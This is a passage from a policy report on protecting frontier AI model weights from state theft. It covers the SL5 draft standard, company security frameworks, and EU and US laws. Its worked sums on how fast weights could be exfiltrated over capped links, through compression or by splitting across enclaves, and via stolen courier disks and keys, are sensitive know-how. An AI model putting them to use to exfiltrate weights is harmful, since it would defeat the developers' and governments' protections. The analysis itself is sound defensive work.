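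In government, an outside authority inspects and accredits such a room, but under the draft the company's own chief security officer or site security manager does this. The Task Force asks whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. Self-certification has the same weakness as the self-attestation that OMB dropped for ordinary software, and a mistake here would do far more harm.

The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a long form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and interviewers also question staff at the top two levels and people who know them. From the third level, employees have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From the fourth, they also have to give notice of travel. People at the fifth level, who look after the weights, accept restrictions that continue after they leave.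 Any operation on the weights needs the approval of two people, at least one of them from the fifth level.

The rule on entering secure rooms could be very hard to follow. Only people at the fifth level may enter unescorted, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Every desk with access to the SL5 network must also be in such a room. Taken literally, these requirements would force a company with 400 researchers to put nearly all of them through its strictest vetting or have weight custodians watch them work. The SL5 Task Force may intend a narrower rule, since it has reworded its vetting guidance to focus on people with unescorted access to weight enclaves, a much smaller group.

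Private vetting is one of the draft's three main open questions. A company can check court records and call former employers, but it cannot search intelligence files for a candidate's contacts with a foreign service. State laws may also restrict how closely it can monitor staff, and the draft lists California and Illinois as difficult places. It is also unclear how to vet the many AI company employees who come from other countries to an equivalent standard. In the reworded guidance, the Task Force says a company could either enter a formal partnership with the government, which gives the strongest assurance but may need new laws, or use the industry's own five-level system.

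### Outside data waits in a separate area

A network with no outside connection still needs a way to bring in data for its models. Under the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, all external data first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from internal systems. Automated detectors check it for poisoned examples, hidden instructions and other content meant to mislead a model. Data that passes moves to the internal systems, and people review what the detectors flag or cannot process. The company keeps samples of the attacks it finds, and records which version of the detector screened each batch so that it can screen old data again when the detectors improve.

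Reviewing every flagged document would take a large staff. A training set of 100 trillion tokens, at 1,000 tokens per document, contains 100 billion documents. If the detectors wrongly flag one in a thousand, people would have to read 100 million documents. Someone who reads 500 a day for 250 days a year would get through 125,000, so the company would need 800 reviewers for a year. The Task Force therefore allows companies to review only a sample, large enough to test how well the detectors work.

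The staging area makes the check hard to skip, which is an improvement on the Profile, where the same duty is one item in a list of tasks. But it doesn't catch poisoned data that the detectors miss. The Task Force lists this problem among its main open questions. It admits that the best available methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers and that a solution depends on research breakthroughs, which may not come. Until the problem is solved, a company could meet the draft's requirements and still train on data that a state had poisoned.

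### How slow the link has to be

A weight enclave needs a connection to the rest of the SL5 network so that people can use the model. The draft limits how fast data can leave over this connection. The limit is in the hardware, so an intruder with an administrator's password can't raise it. Even if nobody noticed the intruder and all the other defences failed, the weights could only leave slowly.

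The time needed to copy a model out over a network link is the model's size in bits divided by the link's speed in bits per second. A two-terabyte model with a trillion weights is 16 trillion bits. Copying it takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes, at ten gigabits a second, an ordinary speed in a data centre. It takes about 185 days at one megabit a second, which is slower than most home connections. To make the theft take two years, the link has to be limited to about 254 kilobits a second.

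A thief who first compressed the weights to four bits each would need only a quarter of the time.

| Speed of the link | Full weights | Weights compressed to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days |
| 254 kilobits a second | 2 years | 6 months |
| 63 kilobits a second | 8 years | 2 years |

A company that wants a two-year delay should therefore plan for the compressed file and set the limit at about 63 kilobits a second. It also has to account for how many enclaves hold the same model. If four do, an intruder who controls all four can take a different quarter of the file from each, which cuts the delay back to six months.

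The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lets the company choose the limit and lists the right threshold as an open question. RAND's tentative figure for SL4, 5% of the size of the weights per year, is about 25 kilobits a second for this model. At that speed, sending the compressed file would take five years.

Whether researchers could work with such a link depends on what they send through it. At four bytes per token, 63 kilobits a second is about 2,000 tokens a second. If an AI agent writes 50 tokens a second, the link can carry the output of 40 agents, far too few for a company that wants to automate its research. The Task Force suggests keeping the model's reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only its conclusions. If nine tenths of what the agents write is reasoning, the same link could serve 400 agents. The model could also send out a short plan for an experiment and let a less capable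 model in the wider network write the code.

The method only works because weights are so much larger than the text a model writes. It is easier to use with larger models, since a model with five trillion weights could have a limit five times as high as a model with one trillion, for the same delay. The Task Force acknowledges that a company that needed to send out video, or the raw results of millions of experiments, might have to find another defence. As with RAND's limits, small secrets such as a new training method could still get out in seconds.

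### Training at more than one site

The draft would make it very difficult to train one model across several data centres, as some companies now do. Each weight enclave has to be in one building, and enclaves may not have direct network connections to one another. Anything too large for the capped link has to travel on encrypted disks.

In the usual method of training at several sites, each site calculates how it would adjust every weight, and the sites average their adjustments before taking the next step. For the trillion-weight model, that could mean sending about two terabytes per step. A run of 100,000 steps over 90 days takes a step every 78 seconds, but the 254-kilobit link would need two years to send the data for one step.

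Couriers would be much faster than the link, since two terabytes fit on one small drive. But a daily delivery allows only 90 exchanges in 90 days, so each site would have to train alone for a day before combining its results with the others'. Some training methods exchange data less often. The Task Force suggests, in an idea it labels speculative, that one exchange a day might be enough for reinforcement learning, where a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. The draft contains no comparable idea for the first stage of training.

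The disks also create a new target. Stealing a disk with a full copy of the weights gets around the bandwidth limit, and the weights' protection then depends on the encryption key. A 256-bit key would cross the 254-kilobit-per-second link in about a millisecond. A state that stole a disk from a courier and had an intruder in the right enclave could have the whole model that day, so the company would need to guard the keys at least as carefully as the weights.

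The last main open question is whether a long-distance line could be safe enough against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If it could, the Task Force might relax the rule, which would make training at several sites much easier. If not, a company at SL5 could only train models as large as its biggest building allows, while rivals without such rules could use all their sites together.

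### A researcher's working day

The SL5 draft's rules are bound to be stricter than those in the Profile, because the draft is for perhaps a handful of companies and NIST wrote the Profile for AI developers in general. The table compares what the two documents mean for someone who works with a protected model.

| Activity | The Profile | The SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Running code on the weights | Permit only indirect access; the company designs the interface | Tested and signed programs only; no interactive coding |
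| Using an outside package | Check its integrity, provenance and security | Hold it in the staging area, then test and sign it before it enters an enclave |
| Copying the weights | Restrict access; approval by several people is one possible measure | Two people approve, one of them a weight custodian; large copies travel on encrypted disks |
| Taking results away | Monitor and limit what users do | Everything that leaves the enclave shares one slow link |
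| Working from home | No specific rule | Impossible, because every access point is in a shielded room |

Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model's error jumped overnight. At a company that follows the Profile, the researcher might run an analysis through an approved program, change a setting and run it again, perhaps 20 times in a morning. At a company that follows the SL5 draft, the researcher would write the analysis in the wider network, try it on a less sensitive model, and submit it for testing and signature. If approval takes a day, 20 attempts take four working weeks. The results would also have to be small, since one gigabyte of raw measurements would take almost nine hours to send over a 254-kilobit-per-second link.

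The company could shorten the wait for approval by approving a flexible set of analysis tools once and letting researchers change only the settings, although every added setting gives an intruder something else to try. AI models could do part of the code review, but the Task Force warns that attackers may write code designed to fool them. The draft does not say how quickly a company should be able to approve a program, which may matter more than any other number to the people who would have to work under the standard.

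### Nevo's national sprint

Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 study, thinks companies will not reach SL5 without the US government. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's 2025 proposal for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, calls for a national effort over two to three years, led from the White House. Like IAPS, Nevo expects companies to spend too little on security on their own, and adds that a company that spends heavily while others don't will fall behind. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) likewise calls for Washington to treat the security of these companies as its own responsibility.

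Much of the proposed work would give companies things they can't easily get for themselves. The NSA would help audit their software, which can run to billions of lines of code. DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure programs automatically and make formal verification usable by people with no training in it. Agencies would share techniques for making hardware tamper-resistant, some of which the government has not yet shared. Officials would develop a screening process for AI staff, possibly with exceptions to employment law. Nevo points to the nuclear industry as a precedent.

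The largest item is a set of secure data centres. A feasibility study would come first, followed by small pilot sites that run finished models but don't do the first stage of training. The government would then build full-scale SL5 facilities with private partners, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these facilities, and public-private partnerships would run them, much as they run the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

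Nevo wants the pilots to also provide emergency protection for models that turn out to be strategically important only after training. This would be useful, but it could be too late for some models. Training on an ordinary cluster leaves checkpoints and backups behind, and a state may have copied one before the model was moved. The company would have to find and delete every old copy, and even then it could never be sure that no one else had one.

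The proposal would also produce evidence, which the debate about SL5 badly lacks. Every quarter, the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems using previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords, and the companies would have to fix any serious weaknesses the agencies found. No commercial testing firm can imitate a state this closely. A series of failed attacks by these agencies would be a much better reason to trust a facility than a certificate from its own security officer.

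### Whether anyone would accept the isolation

Many security specialists have watched a client ask for the highest protection, learn what it involves, and refuse. The client then often adopts something much weaker and treats it as equivalent. Sceptics expect AI companies to do the same. They think the isolated network alone would put any company off, and so would the rules about suppliers, because a developer that accepted them would fall behind those that didn't.

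The draft lets companies weaken it in several ways. A company chooses which models to protect, sets its own bandwidth limit and accredits its own buildings. It could set the limit at one megabit a second and still say it had a hardware limit, even though a thief could copy out the compressed weights in 46 days at that rate.

The Task Force's partial answer is that it does not ask companies to work like this now. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* aims to give them the option of adopting SL5 within six months of deciding to. The Task Force's host, the Institute for Security and Technology, has published more ambitious timelines of three to six months in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* and one to three months in *Lisa Thiergart*. A company would put up the buildings, order the chips and vet the staff in advance, then carry on as before until a model became dangerous or valuable enough to need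 SL5. Nevo similarly argues that developing the tools does not in itself slow anyone down.

This makes the proposal much easier to accept, but the company has the option only if it pays in advance for shielded buildings and custom chips, which would cost a great deal even if it never switched anything on. According to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart*, Thiergart now heads a company called Security Level 5, which is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers. Those trials should show whether researchers can get their work done in such a place, which is hard to judge from a list of controls.

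The model would also remain vulnerable during the six months before the switch, and an attacker could copy two terabytes of weights over a fast link in 27 minutes. The company would therefore have to decide to switch at least six months before a state made the model one of its top targets. An intruder already inside could take the weights before the switch, or hide in equipment that the company later moved into the secure network. The Institute for Security and Technology itself thinks that, on the current path, SL5 will probably arrive after AI has begun to automate AI research.

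Companies would be starting far below SL5. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, so the ratings may be somewhat off. But a six-month move to SL5 would be believable only for a company that already met SL4 in most respects, and nobody has suggested that either company does.

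### Whether weights in use can be protected at all

Some sceptics doubt that SL5 would work even if a company adopted all of it. A model in use has to be decrypted on thousands of chips, which come from factories the company doesn't control, and the company's staff have families and debts that a state could exploit. These sceptics think a state that made the theft a top priority would get in within a couple of years, and that RAND's list of attack methods leaves out some that spies commonly use. Some of RAND's experts took the same view.

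Nobody can refute this with evidence, because no SL5 facility exists to test. But supporters could set a more modest goal than making theft impossible, such as an 80 or 90% chance that a top-priority operation fails for two years. The bandwidth limit helps meet this goal because it works even against an undetected intruder. AI models also age so quickly that a thief who needs two years may end up with an outdated one. A state could still try to steal a disk or bribe two custodians, but its agents would risk arrest in a foreign country, which a hacker can avoid by working from their own.

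The pessimists would rather plan how to limit the harm after a hostile state steals the model. That seems wise whatever one thinks of SL5, though companies may be reluctant to do it because they would have to admit that their defences will probably fail.

SL5 could also be too weak. RAND's top class of attacker has a budget of up to $1 billion, while Nevo expects the secure facilities to cost tens of billions. If a model could do the work of a research laboratory, a rival state might be willing to spend $10 billion to get it. Neither RAND's benchmarks nor the Task Force's draft is presented as enough to stop an operation of that size.

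## What companies promise and what laws require

The SL5 draft and NIST's documents are voluntary, so a developer will protect its weights against a state only if it chooses to or a law requires it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that lists dangerous abilities a model might gain, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Each framework also lists the protections the company plans to add in response. These include securing the weights, because someone who steals them can remove the safeguards the company trained into the model.

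### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the oldest of the three frameworks, and the company has revised it eight times since September 2023. The May 2025 version is unusually clear about which attackers it covers. Its ASL-3 standard, a set of protections for models that could help novices make weapons, is meant to stop activists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that attack many targets with ordinary techniques. It excludes state programmes that specifically target the company and about ten other groups with a state's resources or backing. This puts the limit of its coverage roughly between OC3 and OC4 on RAND's scale.

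The same version narrowed the protection against insiders. Anthropic had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but it now also excluded every "sophisticated insider", defined as anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore still covers theft by employees without such access, such as an accountant, but not by an engineer who works on the model every day.

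Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. It also argued that jailbreaks (requests worded to defeat the safeguards) were more likely to cause this than theft, and that few employees were capable of theft anyway. The argument is reasonable if the worry is amateur weapon-makers, but a rival state's intelligence service would try to recruit those few employees. Eight days after the change, the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

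In the May 2025 version of the policy, Anthropic expected to need 5–10% of its employees in security or related work. It also said it would align where appropriate with guidance including RAND's 2024 report, the NSA's deployment advice, the SSDF and SP 800-53, but it did not list the Profile.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or that could fully automate AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following that recommendation alone. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its protections while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

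In the policy, Anthropic promises to delay development if it is clearly ahead of everyone else with a model that can automate AI research and it cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its competitors with such models can make that case and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. It also warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and that Anthropic's new public risk reports still rely largely on the company's own account.

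The recommended level could become relevant soon. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams, or dramatically speed it up, as early as the start of 2027. The company's main security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a long list of improvements to its internal systems by July 2027. It keeps the list secret, which makes sense because the list would reveal weaknesses, but outsiders therefore can't judge how close the improvements would bring the company to SL4.

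Anthropic has also experimented with the kind of isolation the SL5 draft requires. Its *Previous goals* (2026) records that in May it postponed the first phase of this project by four and a half months to work on other improvements. After early discussions, it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation slows work down, though it had paid little attention to physical security. It planned to run some finished models in isolated environments "in the near future", but announced no such plan for training.

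### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind (2025) first attached recommended security levels to its capability thresholds in February 2025. The April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) raises the level for models that could greatly help with weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. The new level, "Security Level 2+", starts from RAND's SL2 and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The additions may include background checks, a team dedicated to insider risk, and tests that imitate skilled and persistent hacking groups. Some such groups work for states, but stopping states is not the level's stated aim.

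Google DeepMind argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons have few resources, so they are unlikely to be able to steal it. It says models that help with cyberattacks might well interest states, but it expects automated defences to limit the damage from a theft and thinks stronger security would probably not be worth the "costs to innovation".

The argument about weapons has a weakness, because the thief and the weapon-maker could be different people. A criminal group could steal the weights and post them online for anyone to use. Google DeepMind acknowledges that a leak could be highly damaging, but it bases the security level on what the weapon-makers themselves could steal.

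The company recommends SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams at a similar cost. It says the whole field would have to adopt SL4. The company may accept a lower level than it recommends, for instance if its security matches what others apply to similar models. Three developers with weak security could then each justify it by citing the other two.

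An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, supports the higher level for misuse but finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a company policy from April 2025, requires safeguards before release for models rated "High" in capability, and during development as well for models rated "Critical". A critic's analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that the company had not specified what it would do at the Critical level.

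This became a practical problem in August 2026, when OpenAI had a model that might reach the Critical level for hacking. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework. OpenAI described monitors that read the model's reasoning and interrupt risky actions, and security controls that it would recommend to outside testers. The monitors mainly guard against the model's own behaviour rather than theft of the model.

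The other document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dates from May 2026 and describes how the company complies with Californian and European law. OpenAI aligns its security programme with ISO/IEC 27001 and related standards, and auditors check its controls. It encrypts unreleased weights, requires several people to approve access, limits how fast anyone can query them, and by default restricts what running models can send out. RAND's SL2 and SL3 include similar measures.

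This document's security chapter identifies only insiders as attackers. A reader therefore can't tell whether OpenAI is trying to stop foreign intelligence services, and nobody can hold the company to that goal. Anthropic openly excludes targeted state attacks, which is more informative, though less reassuring.

| Company | Attackers it aims to stop | State attackers | Highest RAND level in its current framework |
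|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees without access to the weights | Excluded in 2025 if they target the company | SL4, recommended to the whole industry |
| Google DeepMind | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | Outside the aim of Level 2+ | SL4, provided the whole field adopts it |
| OpenAI | Insiders; no others specified | Not mentioned | None in the 2026 governance framework |

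The published aims are broadly consistent with the outside reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused.

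Under the code's security commitment, each signatory sets a "security goal" that specifies which attackers its measures should stop. The goal must cover non-state outside attackers, insiders, and "other expected threat actors", and must take account of the current and likely future capabilities of the company's models. The code does not name state attackers, but a company with one of the world's best models would find it hard to argue that it did not expect interest from a foreign intelligence service.

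This is close to the small addition that would most improve the Profile, which is a written statement of which attackers a developer means to stop. A regulator can compare the statement with the developer's measures and ask why it omits a state.

The code's measures for weights are also more specific than the Profile's. Signatories keep a register of every device and place where weights are stored, encrypt stored weights to a stated strength, and use confidential computing where feasible. They regularly review who has access to the weights and run background checks on people who could get it. A company may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. The commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one that anyone can already download. This exemption is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model.

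A March 2025 draft set a minimum level of protection equivalent to RAND's SL3. The final code sets no minimum and requires no particular security standard. It does commit signatories to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, interprets as a duty to meet and exceed best practice. Best practice changes, so this requirement could become stricter without an amendment to the code. It could also stay weak if security at all the leading companies stays weak.

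The code seems to have influenced the companies' documents. OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to meet the code, and organises its security measures under the code's headings, such as insider threats and the hardening of interfaces. The attackers that Google DeepMind added in April 2026, insiders and non-state outsiders, are the two that the code names.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for these models. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

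### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that describes its cybersecurity practices for preventing insiders or outsiders from altering or taking unreleased model weights. The framework must also explain how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices.

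The act does not specify which standards a company should cite. A company could cite the Profile, ISO/IEC 27001 or the SL5 draft, and explain that it has adopted all of the document or only a small part. The act also does not set a minimum level of security or mention foreign states.

A developer that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million. There is no penalty for making a weak promise, so developers' lawyers have good reason to prefer vague wording, which may help explain why OpenAI's governance framework is so general. Anthropic describes how it protects weights in a separate document for the Californian law, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and puts its more ambitious recommendations in its voluntary policy.

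SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill. However, the definition of such an incident covers unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, only if it results in death or bodily injury. An intelligence service that stole a model and used it for research would probably cause neither, so the developer could know about the theft and have no duty under this definition to report it.

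New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to describe protections against unauthorised access "including by sophisticated actors", a phrase broad enough to include states. Governor Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing changes that brought it much closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois followed with an act signed in July 2026, which also takes effect in January 2027.

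| Law | Duty on weights | Recognised standard | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Protect the model adequately; signatories of the code also set a security goal and carry out listed measures or equivalents | None compulsory; "state-of-the-art" framework | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a description of security practices for unreleased weights | Explain how the framework incorporates standards; none specified | $1 million per violation |
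| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's after the changes | Similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum European fine is $600 million, or 600 times the maximum for one violation in California. A shielded data centre would cost far more than California's fine, so a company would not build one just to avoid the fine. The state laws may have more effect through publicity, since customers and journalists can read the frameworks and compare them.

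### Who pays for a theft

Critics expect voluntary standards to fall short against states because a developer pays the whole cost of preventing a theft but suffers only part of the harm. Suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $5 billion in lost business and everyone else $50 billion, perhaps because a hostile state uses it to attack power grids. Security measures costing $1 billion would reduce the chance of theft by ten percentage points. They would save the developer an expected $500 million, so its shareholders would lose money on them, even though the expected saving for everyone, including the developer, would be $5.5 billion.

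The figures are invented, but the gap is realistic for theft by a state. A foreign military that steals a model may never compete for the developer's customers, and if nobody discovers the theft, the developer's reputation doesn't suffer either. Delay widens the gap, because if strong security postpones a release by three months, rivals can win customers in the meantime, while the public benefit doesn't appear in anyone's accounts.

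The companies partly agree with their critics. Anthropic calls its situation a collective action problem, and Google DeepMind writes that some protections have much less social value unless everyone adopts them. For model weights, this is true only when models are close substitutes. If three companies have equally good models, a state will attack the least protected one, so the other two companies' extra spending on security does little for the public. A company that is well ahead can't use this as an excuse, because a thief can't get an equally good model elsewhere.

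### The case for leaving it to the companies

Opponents of strict rules reply that developers already have strong reasons to protect their models. Developers spend enormous sums on the weights, and a competitor who obtained them could undercut the company that paid for them. Business customers ask for security certificates before they share their data, and a public breach could lose a developer large contracts. Companies hired security teams, encrypted their weights and published their first frameworks without a law requiring them to.

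These reasons are real, but they apply mainly to thieves who would hurt the business. They are a much weaker argument for spending billions to stop a state. This explains quite well why the companies' stated aims cover criminals, insiders and corporate spies but are vague about states or leave them out.

Opponents also argue that strict rules slow companies down. The SL5 draft's ban on interactive coding shows how large the effect could be, and a country that imposed such rules on its own developers might fall behind one that did not. Rules can also lock in the wrong measures. A law written in 2024 might have required methods for inspecting network traffic that don't work inside a training cluster. A law that sets a goal and lets companies choose how to reach it avoids much of this problem, but it is harder to enforce.

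The last objection is that only large companies can afford to comply, so rules would protect them from new competitors. Thresholds that exempt smaller companies largely avoid this problem. California has a revenue limit, and the Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, proposes covering only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. But a small company with an exceptionally good model would also be exempt, and a state would be just as interested in its weights. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on a model's abilities may make sense later.

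### Lessons from seven other regimes

Governments and industries have dealt with similar problems in other sectors. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), examines seven American systems for enforcing security standards in fields including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The bodies that set up these systems believed that market forces alone would not produce adequate security.

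They found that a working system needs four elements:

- leadership and institutions with enough authority, money and expertise
- security requirements that tell companies what to protect and how well
- ways of verifying compliance, such as audits and reports
- enforcement, through penalties or the loss of benefits

Where one of the four was weak, companies complied less and security had more gaps. Mitch and colleagues add that requirements should be proportionate to a company's risk and resources, and that the affected companies should have a say in designing them.

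By this test, California's law is weakest on the second and third elements. The state can enforce it, but each company writes its own requirements, and no state inspectors check the weights. The European system is stronger because it has a regulator with power to investigate and a list of expected measures, but each company still proposes which attackers it will defend against.

The study then sets out four options for AI. Under the first, Congress would pass a law creating an institute in the Commerce Department to set standards for high-risk developers. The institute would check compliance through inspections and its own attempts to break in, and it could suspend the operations of a company that did not comply. Only this option's outline includes explicit goals for protection against states.

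The second option uses federal purchasing, by extending the existing programme for approving cloud services so that a developer would need authorisation to sell to agencies. The SSDF attestation, since dropped, was a weaker version. The rules could not be very demanding, because a developer that found them too strict could give up its federal customers.

Under the third option, an industry consortium would certify its members, with outside auditors and a public register. Under the fourth, developers would regulate themselves with more help from the government, which could share threat intelligence and give them access to official break-in tests and staff vetting. Access to vetting would address one of the SL5 draft's main open questions.

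| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in limiting the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification led by industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

These ratings are judgements based on the case studies, interviews and existing literature, since nobody has tried any of the three formal systems on AI developers. The options that provide more security are also more burdensome, so the ratings don't determine which is best. Mitch and colleagues say the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous one expects AI to become and how much one trusts the market. Certification by industry is a reasonable choice for someone who mainly fears criminals, but a poor one for someone who fears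 states, because a consortium that needs voluntary members can't easily demand isolated networks and restrictions on foreign travel.

The options can also be combined. Intelligence sharing and vetting would be useful under a mandatory system too, and the government could offer them now while Congress debates the rest.

### Proposals to Washington in late 2026

Two proposals from the second half of 2026 would give the federal government a larger role. On 30 November, Feldman and colleagues called for eight presidential measures to secure leading AI companies. A president can act faster than Congress, but a successor can undo such measures quickly, as happened to the order that commissioned the Profile.

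The other proposal came in August from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit group. The group wants the government to add AI to the 16 sectors it already treats as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency for cyber threats (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). The new sector would include model weights, data centres, chips and the platforms that serve models to users. The group argues that one attack could spread across several other sectors because so many of them now depend on a few models. It also considers the infrastructure vulnerable to physical attack, and Iranian drones have already struck Amazon's data centres.

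Designation would give companies access to federal help, often free, including threat intelligence, security software and assistance after an attack. This would be useful against states, since intelligence agencies know things about foreign hackers that no company can find out for itself. But a developer could accept all the services Johnson describes without moving its weights to a safer place. In RAND's terms, designation alone would be closer to the fourth option than the first.

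Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told Johnson that he expects frontier models to count as critical infrastructure eventually, perhaps within an existing sector such as information technology. He noted that the space and cloud computing industries have asked for the same status, and predicted that agencies would fight over which of them leads on AI security.

The presidential memo of June 2026 came before either proposal. It assigns national security agencies to guard frontier models but does not set a security level the companies must meet.
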